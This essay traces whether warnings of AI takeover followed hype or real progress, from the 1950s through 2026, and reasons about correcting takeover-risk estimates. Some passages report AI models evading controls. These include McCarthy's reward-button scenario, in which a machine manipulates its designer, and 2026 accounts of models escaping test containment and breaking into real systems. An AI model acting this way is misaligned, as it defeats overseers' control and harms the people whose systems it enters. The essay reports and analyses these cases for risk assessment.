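Hype can be measured by government funding, the number of AI companies, the volume of press coverage or the share prices of firms that depend on AI. These measures don't always rise and fall together. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) found that coverage of AI in The New York Times was at its lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. But Haigh's chart in Communications of the ACM shows references to AI in English-language books still falling in 2010. Books probably lag behind newspapers because they take longer to write.

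Warnings should be measured as a share of everything written about AI, since a boom increases writing in every tone. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share of articles with language about danger, including crime and weapons, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

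That is about 300 articles with such language before the launch and 2,260 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would have been about 1,900 after the launch. Roughly four-fifths of the increase therefore came from the greater volume of coverage and the rest from a change in its tone.

The share of articles that use the language of danger can also overstate the change. An article counts if a single sentence about AI uses such language, so articles that say more about AI are more likely to count, and the average number of mentions per article rose by a third after the launch. Ryazanov and colleagues also used software that sorts language into types of situation, such as "warning" or "leadership". The types related to danger rose from 1.76% of the total to 2.19%, an increase of about a quarter, so longer discussions of AI can't explain the whole change.

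### The end of the first boom

Fear of AI clearly followed hype at least once, but people feared for their jobs rather than a takeover. In the late 1950s, Simon and Newell's forecasts helped persuade Americans that "cybernation", a blend of cybernetics and automation, would put many of them out of work. Garvey recounts that President Kennedy called technological unemployment the major domestic challenge of the 1960s. The US Department of Labor listed more than 800 publications on the subject from 1956 to 1963. The alarm faded later in the 1960s, when it became clear that the AI pioneers could not keep their promises.

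Takeover warnings tracked the first boom less closely. Wiener and Good gave warnings during it, but Butler and Turing had given theirs before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Powell's archival reconstruction of the 1972 meeting at the Villa Serbelloni offers a rare record of what researchers were saying to each other as the boom ended.

By August 1970, Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, was talking to the Rockefeller Foundation about the meeting. In April 1971 he promised to address "some very startling social repercussions" of the research. The threats he listed were unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers, and he said nothing about benefits. He planned to call the meeting *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*.

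By the time the group met in June 1972, the title had become *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*, and the participants were to discuss good applications as well as bad ones. Powell suggests that Michie had become preoccupied with defending his field. The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review work on AI. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given this apparently independent review a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite strong. Haigh goes further, writing in *Communications of the ACM* that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

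Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He opposed funding the ambitious work meant to join the two, including building robots, and singled out Michie's research for criticism. Michie had expected trouble, writing in February 1972 that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it".

Powell's explanation is plausible, but the dates don't prove it. According to letters that Agar cites, the head of the council wrote to Lighthill in September 1971, five months after Michie had promised startling repercussions. If Michie changed the title before September, the review can't have been the reason. The new title also closely resembles the title of a paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, "Social Implications of Intelligent Machines", which Michie had sent to the foundation to show why the meeting deserved money.

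Takeover also came up under the broader agenda. Michie asked about it directly in his questionnaire. One participant, Cordell Green, listed in an outline the loss of freedom as people handed decisions to machines, and the loss of control over systems too complex to understand. Both are closer to takeover than anything on Michie's list of April 1971. The group would not act, however. Its members signed a conclusion that computing was having increasingly important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

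### McCarthy's case for waiting

John McCarthy had reached much the same conclusion before the meeting. In April 1972 he told Michie that machines could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, and that this might take five hundred years or only five. He said this five years before the earliest such remark that Muehlhauser found, which makes Minsky's later claim that he held the same view in about 1970 a little more credible.

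McCarthy also described how people might lose control of a machine that improved itself in ways they did not understand. If they programmed it to get its designer to press a reward button, it might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. McCarthy thought existing work of this kind was too primitive to be dangerous. He also thought policy could wait, because people who understood intelligence well enough to create it would know much more about the consequences and could ask the machine for advice. He attended the meeting, although he doubted it would be worth anyone's time.

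In May 1973 he set out his views again in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memo meant to inform government support for the field, particularly ARPA's. He called progress in AI theory "disappointingly slow". He believed that people could prevent AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, even in a war. He saw the main danger as "the bad guys" using AI successfully in a conflict. He thought little could or should be done about control until people understood intelligence better.

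McCarthy did not mention the reward button in the memo, so he may have been more careful with a funder than with a friend. But he did not have to mention control, and a year earlier he had given Michie the same argument for waiting, so fear for his funding does not explain his position well.

Michie was more persistent. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Lord Balfour, the banker in the group, told him there seemed to be little support for it. He then tried to hold another meeting on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time failed to find the money and participants.

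These failures came during the supposed first AI winter, but Michie's colleagues had already been lukewarm in June 1972, before Lighthill's report came out and before Congress restricted what ARPA could fund. Cuts may have made the later meetings harder to arrange, but they didn't cause the initial lack of interest. Weizenbaum still published his attack on handing decisions to computers during the winter, in 1976. Michie, who had tried for years to get his colleagues to discuss the dangers, accused him of "demagogy".

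### Expert systems and the wrong kind of fear

The 1980s are a better test, because hype about AI soared while forecasts of human-level AI remained rare. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The computer maker DEC boasted that two expert systems, one of which turned customers' orders into working configurations, saved it more than $40 million a year. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-systems company, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week. Governments also funded AI, with a billion-dollar programme in the United States and, according to Garvey, a European one of $1.5 billion over five years.

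The expert systems boom seems to have produced few takeover warnings, which suggests that hype alone does not lead to them. Minsky and Moravec did write about the danger in those years, but neither seems to have been overconfident about expert systems.

Fast and Horvitz provide the closest thing to a count for this period. They found that the share of AI articles in The New York Times mentioning a loss of control was less than a third as high in the 1980s as in the mid-2010s. Their main data start in 1986, so they miss the early years of the boom. For 1956 to 1986 they had only short abstracts, and 40 of these mentioned AI, starting in 1977. The early 1980s abstracts included the first article about fears that people would lose their jobs to AI and the first report of a robot killing a factory worker.

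Another possible source, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, is a timeline of ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe, up to 1993. But it is incomplete and includes only significant new ideas, so it can't show how often people repeated old ones. Perhaps a search of 1980s magazines would find many forgotten warnings. *The Terminator* (1984) depicts machines trying to exterminate humanity, but its makers need not have believed this might happen.

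Many AI researchers in these years worried that their own field would collapse. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a worst case in which military projects failed, every start-up failed and researchers hurriedly renamed their work. Some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow a nuclear war. Much of what he described had happened by the end of the decade. Complaints in The New York Times that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

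### Organised concern in the long winter

Organised concern about takeover grew while AI was out of fashion. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, says the AI winter lasted through the 1990s and early 2000s. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, from 1995 until Judea Pearl did in 2011. Yet Vinge gave his talk on the Singularity in 1993, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

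The worry also reached mainstream AI researchers before the boom returned. In 2008 and 2009 their main American association ran a study of the long-term future of AI, which included a meeting at Asilomar in California. The New York Times reported on its front page that the scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The newspaper's coverage of AI began to rise shortly afterward.

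There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, the organisations were tiny, and a few determined people can found an institute in any year. Second, technology in general was still popular when AI was not. Joy's essay in *Wired* appeared within weeks of the peak of the dot-com boom, and the futurists of the 1990s based many of their dates on the growth of computing power, which had continued throughout the winter. The people giving warnings may therefore have been responding to hype about technology in general. But the warnings continued after the dot-com boom collapsed, and Bostrom's institute opened several years later.

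The term "AI" had also become unfashionable, and researchers developing neural networks mostly called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". Counting uses of "AI" therefore makes the winter look more severe than it was.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, a co-chair of the Asilomar study, made the longest count of hopes and fears about AI. They gathered every article The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all, and picked out the just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers per paragraph to judge how optimistic it was and to tick any hopes or concerns it expressed from a list that included better healthcare and a loss of control.

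The workers found only 231 mentions of a loss of control in thirty years, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs. But as a share of the articles about AI, these mentions became more than three times as common as in the 1980s, so the growth in coverage can't explain the rise. It came during the current boom, which supports the idea that warnings follow hype.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, so the growing fear of losing control of AI was not part of a general turn towards pessimism. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises other long-run studies of the press, most of which also found positive coverage, though one found an increasingly critical tone. Readers of The New York Times in 2015 were probably seeing both more enthusiasm about AI and more fear of losing control of it.

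The figure for loss of control is rough. Because the concern was so rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about 81% of the ticked paragraphs expressed it. If the same rate held for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine.

Some of the genuine ones were not warnings either. The instructions listed Skynet, the murderous computer network in *The Terminator*, and the 2015 film *Ex Machina* as examples of a loss of control, so a film review could count. As in the ChatGPT study, an article counted if a single paragraph qualified, so longer articles about AI would raise the share.

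Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognise the same concern in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise. The newspaper's editors alone are therefore unlikely to have caused the rise, though Reddit's users may have been discussing the same news.

### The peak of 2014 to 2015

Several famous people warned of takeover or extinction within a few months in 2014. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. In October Elon Musk called AI our biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognising images and speech, and Google had bought DeepMind at the beginning of the year, so both progress and investment could have prompted the warnings.

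Musk fits the suspicion that warnings of AI takeover tracked overconfident forecasts. In November 2014, a comment under his name appeared briefly on the website Edge, putting the risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in November 2024 without an AI takeover. Hawking, by contrast, gave no date, and Bostrom had long acknowledged how uncertain the timing was. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect human-level AI soon.

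In a 2015 British Science Association poll, one person in three thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. Without an earlier poll with the same question, we can't tell whether the publicity had frightened them.

### ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio

The warnings of 2023 were more numerous and came from people with more authority. In March, thousands of people, including Bengio and Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

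Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to the current boom, had left Google at the start of that month so that he could speak freely. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines were 30 to 50 years or more away from becoming smarter than people, but no longer did. A few days later he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he and other leading researchers had also shortened their forecasts. They had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He worried most that it might be only about five years away, because people would need longer than that to deal with the dangers.

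Shorter timelines did lead Hinton and Bengio to warn about AI, but both had previously expected slow progress and changed their minds when AI improved faster than that. If their new forecasts turn out to be right, their old ones were too cautious. Hinton had also come to think that digital systems might be better learners than brains, because many copies of a model can share what each of them learns. That is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it would also make such AI more dangerous whenever it arrived.

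Most AI researchers did not become more worried between 2022 and 2023, since surveys in both years found the same median risk estimate. The 2023 peak in warnings therefore came more from a few prominent people changing their minds and a huge increase in coverage than from a change of opinion across the field.

Most of the alarm in the press was not about takeover either. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 200 sentences about danger from before ChatGPT and 200 from after it. The share that described AI as the source of the danger about doubled, from 35% to 64% according to one reader and from 31% to 67.5% according to the other. Much of the increase concerned particular abuses, such as AI-assisted fraud. Very broad or unspecified threats also doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the sentences. Most takeover warnings would belong in that group, but so would many vaguer worries. The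 articles stop at the end of May 2023, so they cover the open letter and Hinton's departure but include almost nothing written after the statement on extinction.

Public concern also rose, and then stayed high. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. This persistence suggests people weren't only reacting to the excitement around ChatGPT. By October 2026, a majority of Americans wanted slower progress, according to AP-NORC's "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". The survey questions covered many issues, including jobs and privacy, so the results are weak evidence of how many people feared a takeover.

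### The doubts of late 2025

Confidence in AI dipped in the second half of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and many users found it less of an advance than they had expected. By December, *MIT Technology Review* was running its "Hype Correction" stories. If takeover warnings depended on hype, some of the people giving them should have stopped.

The best-known warnings did not fade in late 2025. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. In October, Hinton and Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Both were still worried when *MIT Technology Review* published its interviews in December. Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later around this time but did not withdraw his warnings.

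This is only a weak test. A book that comes out in September must have been written well before the summer's disappointments, and people who have staked their reputations on warning of a danger are unlikely to stop after a few bad months. The doubts were also about the pace of progress, while investment in data centres was still heavy. A better test would be whether fewer *new* people began to warn, but nobody seems to have counted them.

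### Falling shares and growing alarm in 2026

In autumn 2026 investors lost confidence while AI was improving very quickly. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record ("AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...", The Next Web, November 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction ("Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", November 2026). None of these worries implies that AI had stopped improving, and two weeks later METR reported that the time horizons it measures were still growing rapidly.

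Meanwhile, people inside the leading companies grew more alarmed. In November 2026, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests, and some insiders thought training should stop. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

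If warnings followed only the mood of investors, they should have become rarer that month. But some caution is needed, because a company that calls its models dangerously powerful is also advertising them. The alarm may also have contributed to the fall in share prices, since investors who expected new restrictions on AI would have had a reason to sell. And a model can be unsafe to release without being able to take over, though difficulty in controlling models is what takeover warnings are about.

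A few months of falling share prices also do not amount to an AI winter. Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that the busts after earlier booms reduced research funding as well as commercial investment. That had not happened by early December.

### Investors' mood or AI's abilities?

The peaks of 2014 to 2015 and of 2023 don't show whether warnings follow money or progress, because money and progress were both rising. Periods when the two diverged are more useful.

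| Period | Money and mood | Progress in AI | Takeover warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Boom | Useful narrow programs, little sign of human-level AI | Few found |
| 1990s and early 2000s | AI out of fashion | Slow, though computers became much faster | Few people, but increasingly organised |
| Late 2025 | Heavy spending, growing doubts | Continued, but disappointed many | Best-known warners carried on |
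| Autumn 2026 | Shares fell sharply | Very fast | Grew inside leading companies |

Investors' mood matches the warnings in this table poorly. If warnings had followed it, we would expect many in the 1980s, few new organisations in the winter that followed, and less alarm in autumn 2026. AI's abilities match the table better, since they fit the 1980s and 2026. They fit the 1990s only if we count faster computers as progress towards AI, as Vinge and Moravec did.

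Press coverage may follow hype more closely than the people giving the warnings do. Hinton decided to speak out because of what the new models could do, but far more people heard him because ChatGPT had made AI the biggest story in technology. This would explain why the number of alarming articles rises steeply in a boom, while many of the people quoted in them keep worrying after it ends.

People can reasonably worry more about a technology as it becomes more powerful, so a link between progress and warnings is not a sign of credulity. People can still misjudge what progress means. Samuel's checkers program impressed Wiener in 1960, but it turned out that a machine could be excellent at checkers and useless at almost everything else. Hinton and Bengio were reacting to systems that could already do far more kinds of things, so they are less likely to have made the same mistake.

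## How should this record change today's estimates of takeover risk?

The record is a good reason to be less certain about when human-level AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to think it would be safe. Early forecasts put human-level AI decades too soon, while most forecasters since about 2021 have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Correcting for past errors can therefore raise or lower an estimate of takeover risk in the next few years. Lowering an estimate of how dangerous human-level AI would be once it existed requires evidence that the people warning of takeover are overconfident about that danger too.

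### Correcting the date

Risk by a date is the product of two probabilities:

*risk by a date = probability of human-level AI by that date × probability of takeover by that date if it arrives*

Anyone who thinks less capable AI could take over has to add that risk separately.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, and thinks takeover would then have a 20% chance of following soon afterwards. The ten-year risk of takeover is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If such confident dates have come true only a quarter as often as forecasters claimed, the 80% falls to 20%, and the ten-year risk falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The correction doesn't change the chance of takeover once human-level AI exists, so if it arrived in year eleven instead, this forecaster would still put that chance at 20%.

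The "quarter" is invented, and nobody could calculate a real figure from the old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found that forecasters had rarely said how confident they were. Many forecasts were also too vague to check, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He noticed that people who disagree about whether long-range forecasting works tend to list a few successes or failures that support their own view.

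The same formula works for forecasts that predicted progress too late. A sceptic might give human-level AI a 10% chance within ten years and accept the 20%, which makes the risk 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that then happened. Those results probably had the same cause, so they don't justify multiplying every 10% forecast by ten. But if things the sceptic considers 10% likely happen 30% of the time, the risk triples to 6%.

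Applying the correction to odds avoids impossible results at higher probabilities, such as tripling 40% to get 120%. Raising a probability from 10% to 30% changes the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, which multiplies them by almost four. The same correction would raise 40% to about 72%.

Someone who doesn't know whether the next forecast will be too early or too late should widen the range of dates rather than shift it. In the invented example below, the forecaster starts confident that human-level AI will arrive between 2029 and 2036, then spreads some of that probability over earlier and later years. The conditional risk of takeover stays at 20% throughout.

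| | By end of 2028 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, original forecast | 5% | 80% | 99% |
| Takeover, original forecast | 1% | 16% | 20% |
| Human-level AI, wider dates | 15% | 60% | 90% |
| Takeover, wider dates | 3% | 12% | 18% |

Widening the range of dates triples the risk of takeover by 2028, takes a quarter off the risk by 2036, and makes little difference to the risk by 2060. A forecaster who becomes less certain about timing should therefore worry more about the next two years.

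### Disputes about the second number

Much of today's disagreement is about what would happen after human-level AI arrived, so correcting the dates can't settle it. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute don't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. But they are close to certain about the danger, and expect an unprecedented catastrophe if people build such AI this decade. If "close to certain" means 90%, halving the probability of early arrival from 60% to 30% would still leave a 27% risk of catastrophe.

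Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, rejects the danger without assuming that powerful AI is far off. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence, and that people would have other AI systems to help them fight back if he is wrong. Yudkowsky made a similar assumption about intelligence in the 1990s. Whether Franzen is right depends on how machines acquire their goals, which can't be determined from a record of missed dates.

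The 20% is also very uncertain. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argued that averages are misleading when people multiply conditional probabilities that could be wrong by factors of ten or a hundred. For example, someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39% has an average of 20%, although human-level AI would be fairly safe in one of those two cases. Bates's best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%. The average is still the right number for a single bet, but a wide spread makes research more valuable, because it could show which case we are in.

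### Why might short timelines and warnings go together?

Where warners do have short timelines, there are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different correction.

The first is that people speak out when a danger seems urgent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that he spoke partly because of an incident in July, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of another company's systems. A researcher who was just as worried but expected another thirty years of slow progress would have had less reason to resign then. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, two speakers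 argued that if the danger is centuries away, acting now is unlikely to help and future people will be better placed to deal with it.

If urgency explains the link, the people who warn publicly are the worried people who expect human-level AI soonest. Worried people in general would then expect it later than these warnings suggest, roughly by the gap of about a decade between public statements and surveys. This is no reason to lower estimates of the risk of takeover if human-level AI is built, because people who expect it later may think it equally dangerous and keep quiet.

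Another possibility is that journalists and historians record the people with the most striking views. *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 167 million views within days. Few people would resign publicly over a risk they put at 2%, and such a resignation would get less attention.

Opinions vary enough for this to matter. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives figures for 1,321 AI researchers who estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in 2023. Their median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. About 66 of them therefore said 70% or more, which is enough to supply a journalist with alarming quotations, and at least as many said 0%. Looking at the whole group instead of the people who get quoted corrects for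 this, but again it doesn't affect what any one person should believe about the danger.

Asking a chatbot is no substitute for looking at the whole group of researchers. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, so they suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among the researchers.

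Overconfidence could also explain the link, if the people who are too sure that AI will arrive soon are also too sure that it will be disastrous. Of the four explanations, only this one justifies discounting the conditional risk. Garfinkel, in his critique of Yudkowsky, argued for discounting one person's estimates of that risk.

Readers can discount an overconfident warning without dismissing it. Armstrong and colleagues examined a paper in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of many designs would have certain potentially dangerous drives. They concluded that the paper worked much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what would happen. Most overconfident warnings should probably be read the same way, as describing a serious possibility rather than a near-certainty.

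People who say the risk is low can be overconfident too, so correcting for overconfidence can raise an estimate as well as lower it. If a forecaster's 99% predictions come true 70% of the time, their 99% chance of doom should become 70%. If one in twenty of the things a forecaster calls practically impossible happens, their 0.1% chance of doom should become 5%. Samuel's tiny estimate of the chance of copying the brain would need to be raised.

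The remaining explanation is that real progress in AI gives people good reason both to expect human-level AI sooner and to talk about the danger, as Hinton and Bengio did in 2023. In that case readers needn't discount the warnings, but they should avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has already changed their expected date for human-level AI because of METR's measurements shouldn't change it again because a famous researcher was impressed by the same models.

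Several of these explanations may be true at once. To tell them apart, researchers could follow a few hundred AI experts for several years, asking each year for their forecast dates and conditional risk estimates. They would also score the experts' short-range forecasts and record who spoke publicly and whom the press quoted.

| Explanation | What the study would find |
|---|---|
| Urgency | People start to speak out when their own dates get closer, without giving a higher conditional risk |
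| Recording of striking views | Warners whom the press quotes are more extreme than warners it ignores |
| Shared overconfidence | People with early dates and high conditional risks are also too confident on questions with known answers |
| Real progress | Worried and unworried people move their dates after the same results |

In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, which is mild evidence against shared overconfidence. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast dates 13 years earlier without raising their median estimate of risk, which is consistent with real progress. A better test of overconfidence about danger would use conditional questions that resolve within a year or two. For example, forecasters could estimate how likely a model is to evade its controls in testing if it can do a month of unsupervised work.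 If a forecaster is repeatedly too pessimistic on such questions, that is a reason to discount their estimate of takeover risk too.

### The argument from failed prophecies

Many people reject takeover warnings for a simpler reason, that past alarms were wrong. A single failed alarm proves very little, so a more careful version of this argument would count every alarm about the end of humanity or of human control. If there had been 50 and all had failed, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next one was right at about 2%. The rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes.

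Supporters of this argument can add that people keep raising alarms because predicting disaster brings attention, followers and sometimes money, whether or not the disaster is real. Earlier alarms usually came with arguments too, and many listeners couldn't find the mistake in them. A reader who can't refute the case for AI takeover is in much the same position, so on this view they shouldn't treat it as the exception.

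Forecasters call grouping a new case with similar old ones "taking the outside view". Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that this improves accuracy in at least some fields, but they also note that people rarely justify why their examples belong together. This reference-class problem is severe for AI takeover, because how the record should change our estimates depends almost entirely on which group we choose. AI takeover belongs with predictions of human extinction, none of which has come true. It also belongs with warnings about new products, and the people who warned about tobacco and leaded petrol were right. A third group is predictions that machines would master some human skill, many of which came true decades late, as Simon's did for chess.

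Most takeover warnings were about machines that nobody has built yet, so the lack of a takeover so far doesn't show that they were wrong. Only warnings with deadlines, such as Musk's in 2014, can have failed so far. There are far fewer of those, and several came from the same few people.

In 2024, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded to the simple argument that AI is another false alarm, after someone had compared fear of AI to old fears about coffee. He pointed out that people have also worried too little about things that turned out to be terrible, including tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. The argument would need evidence that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anybody had shown this. The coffee example was also shaky, because kings had feared that coffee houses would cause revolution, and the coffee houses did help to cause it.

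Alexander admitted that he once liked an argument from his own side that had the same flaw. Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story can make someone a little less sure that superhuman AI is impossible, but it is only one example.

Alexander's reply refutes arguments that rest on one or two examples. It is weaker against the count of 50 alarms, because his examples, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, killed many people but did not threaten everyone. A defender of the count could accept all of them and still say that predictions of the end of humanity have never been right.

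But we should expect that perfect record however dangerous the world is, because people can only look back from a world that humans still control. Imagine 1,000 worlds where takeover has a 1% chance each decade, and 1,000 where it has a 30% chance. After fifty years, humans will still control about 951 of the safer worlds and 168 of the more dangerous ones. Historians in all 1,119 will find that every past warning of takeover was a false alarm.

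Survival may still be some evidence of safety. Most of the surviving worlds in the example are safe, so people who didn't know at first which kind they lived in might reasonably feel somewhat reassured. Philosophers disagree about whether that inference is sound. The dispute hardly matters for AI yet, because until recently no machine could have taken over even in the most dangerous world.

Near misses are more useful because people survive to study them. According to Hall, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic first called these mainly operational failures, but after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, thinks the incidents so far have generally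 been security problems, which people have long experience of fighting, though he won't predict the future. Neither interpretation proves much about takeover, but both concern things AI has actually done.

### A journalist who dismissed the early worriers

People can also be wrong to dismiss a warning, as Dylan Matthews was. In 2015 he went to an effective altruism conference expecting to hear about mosquito nets and farm animals, and found most people talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared a movement able to help the world's poorest people was getting distracted by a technology that didn't exist. In 2026 he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong.

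He had relied on two rules of thumb. He assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, and they weren't. He also distrusted any argument that needed a lot of imagination. Both rules would have protected him from the nanotechnology panic of 1999. But most computer scientists hadn't foreseen how well neural networks would work, so he could infer little from their lack of preparation.

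Matthews now gives more weight to this group's forecasts, partly because some of its members have done well on questions whose answers are now known. He cites predictions about 2025 by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who erred mainly by expecting AI companies to earn much less than they did. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, the total was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

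His change of mind supports the first number in the formula much more than the second. The people he met were right that AI would become very important, but we don't yet know whether they were right about takeover, and he notes that they disagreed about it among themselves. He also remembers the ones who succeeded, several of whom now have influential jobs in AI, though he does mention the Extropians as a group whose speculation went badly wrong. He works for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety. Even so, his 2015 article is a useful warning against assuming that dismissing a strange idea is always the cautious choice.

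### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for this risk.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have to rest on personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, but AI has never caused human extinction, and nothing else is similar enough. Astronomers can use a theory to estimate the risk from asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how often large ones should happen, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from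 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less.

They argue that a good track record wouldn't solve the problem, because we can learn almost nothing from someone's answers to ordinary questions about how well they judge rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the exact probability of everything, and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two answer different sets of questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

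These figures overstate the problem. If both forecasters answered the *same* questions, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Many disputes about AI also involve larger probabilities. Under the same assumptions, about 1,000 shared questions would be enough to detect a forecaster who never gave a probability below 10%. That is still a lot of questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that someone good at forecasting elections may be bad at forecasting AI takeover.

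They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their deepest objection is that a government that restricts what people can do must be able to explain why, and "some experts guessed 10%" is not an explanation. They do think forecasts of AI milestones are useful, because researchers can score them, so they accept that a forecaster can earn trust about the date in the formula but not about the danger.

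The usual reply is that governments have to act on some estimate, even if they never write it down. A government that leaves AI unregulated acts as though the risk is small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about something unprecedented. They recommended policies that would help even if the risk was negligible. One of their readers thought that, given the uncertainty, the policies should also help if the risk was high.

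A harder problem, raised by another reader, is that it is unclear what "doing nothing" about AI risk would mean. People can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody acts to reduce it. But without human activity there would be no AI risk, and companies already try to make their AI controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Someone who says 10% may be assuming that people will respond well to the danger, and someone who says 50% may be assuming that they won't.

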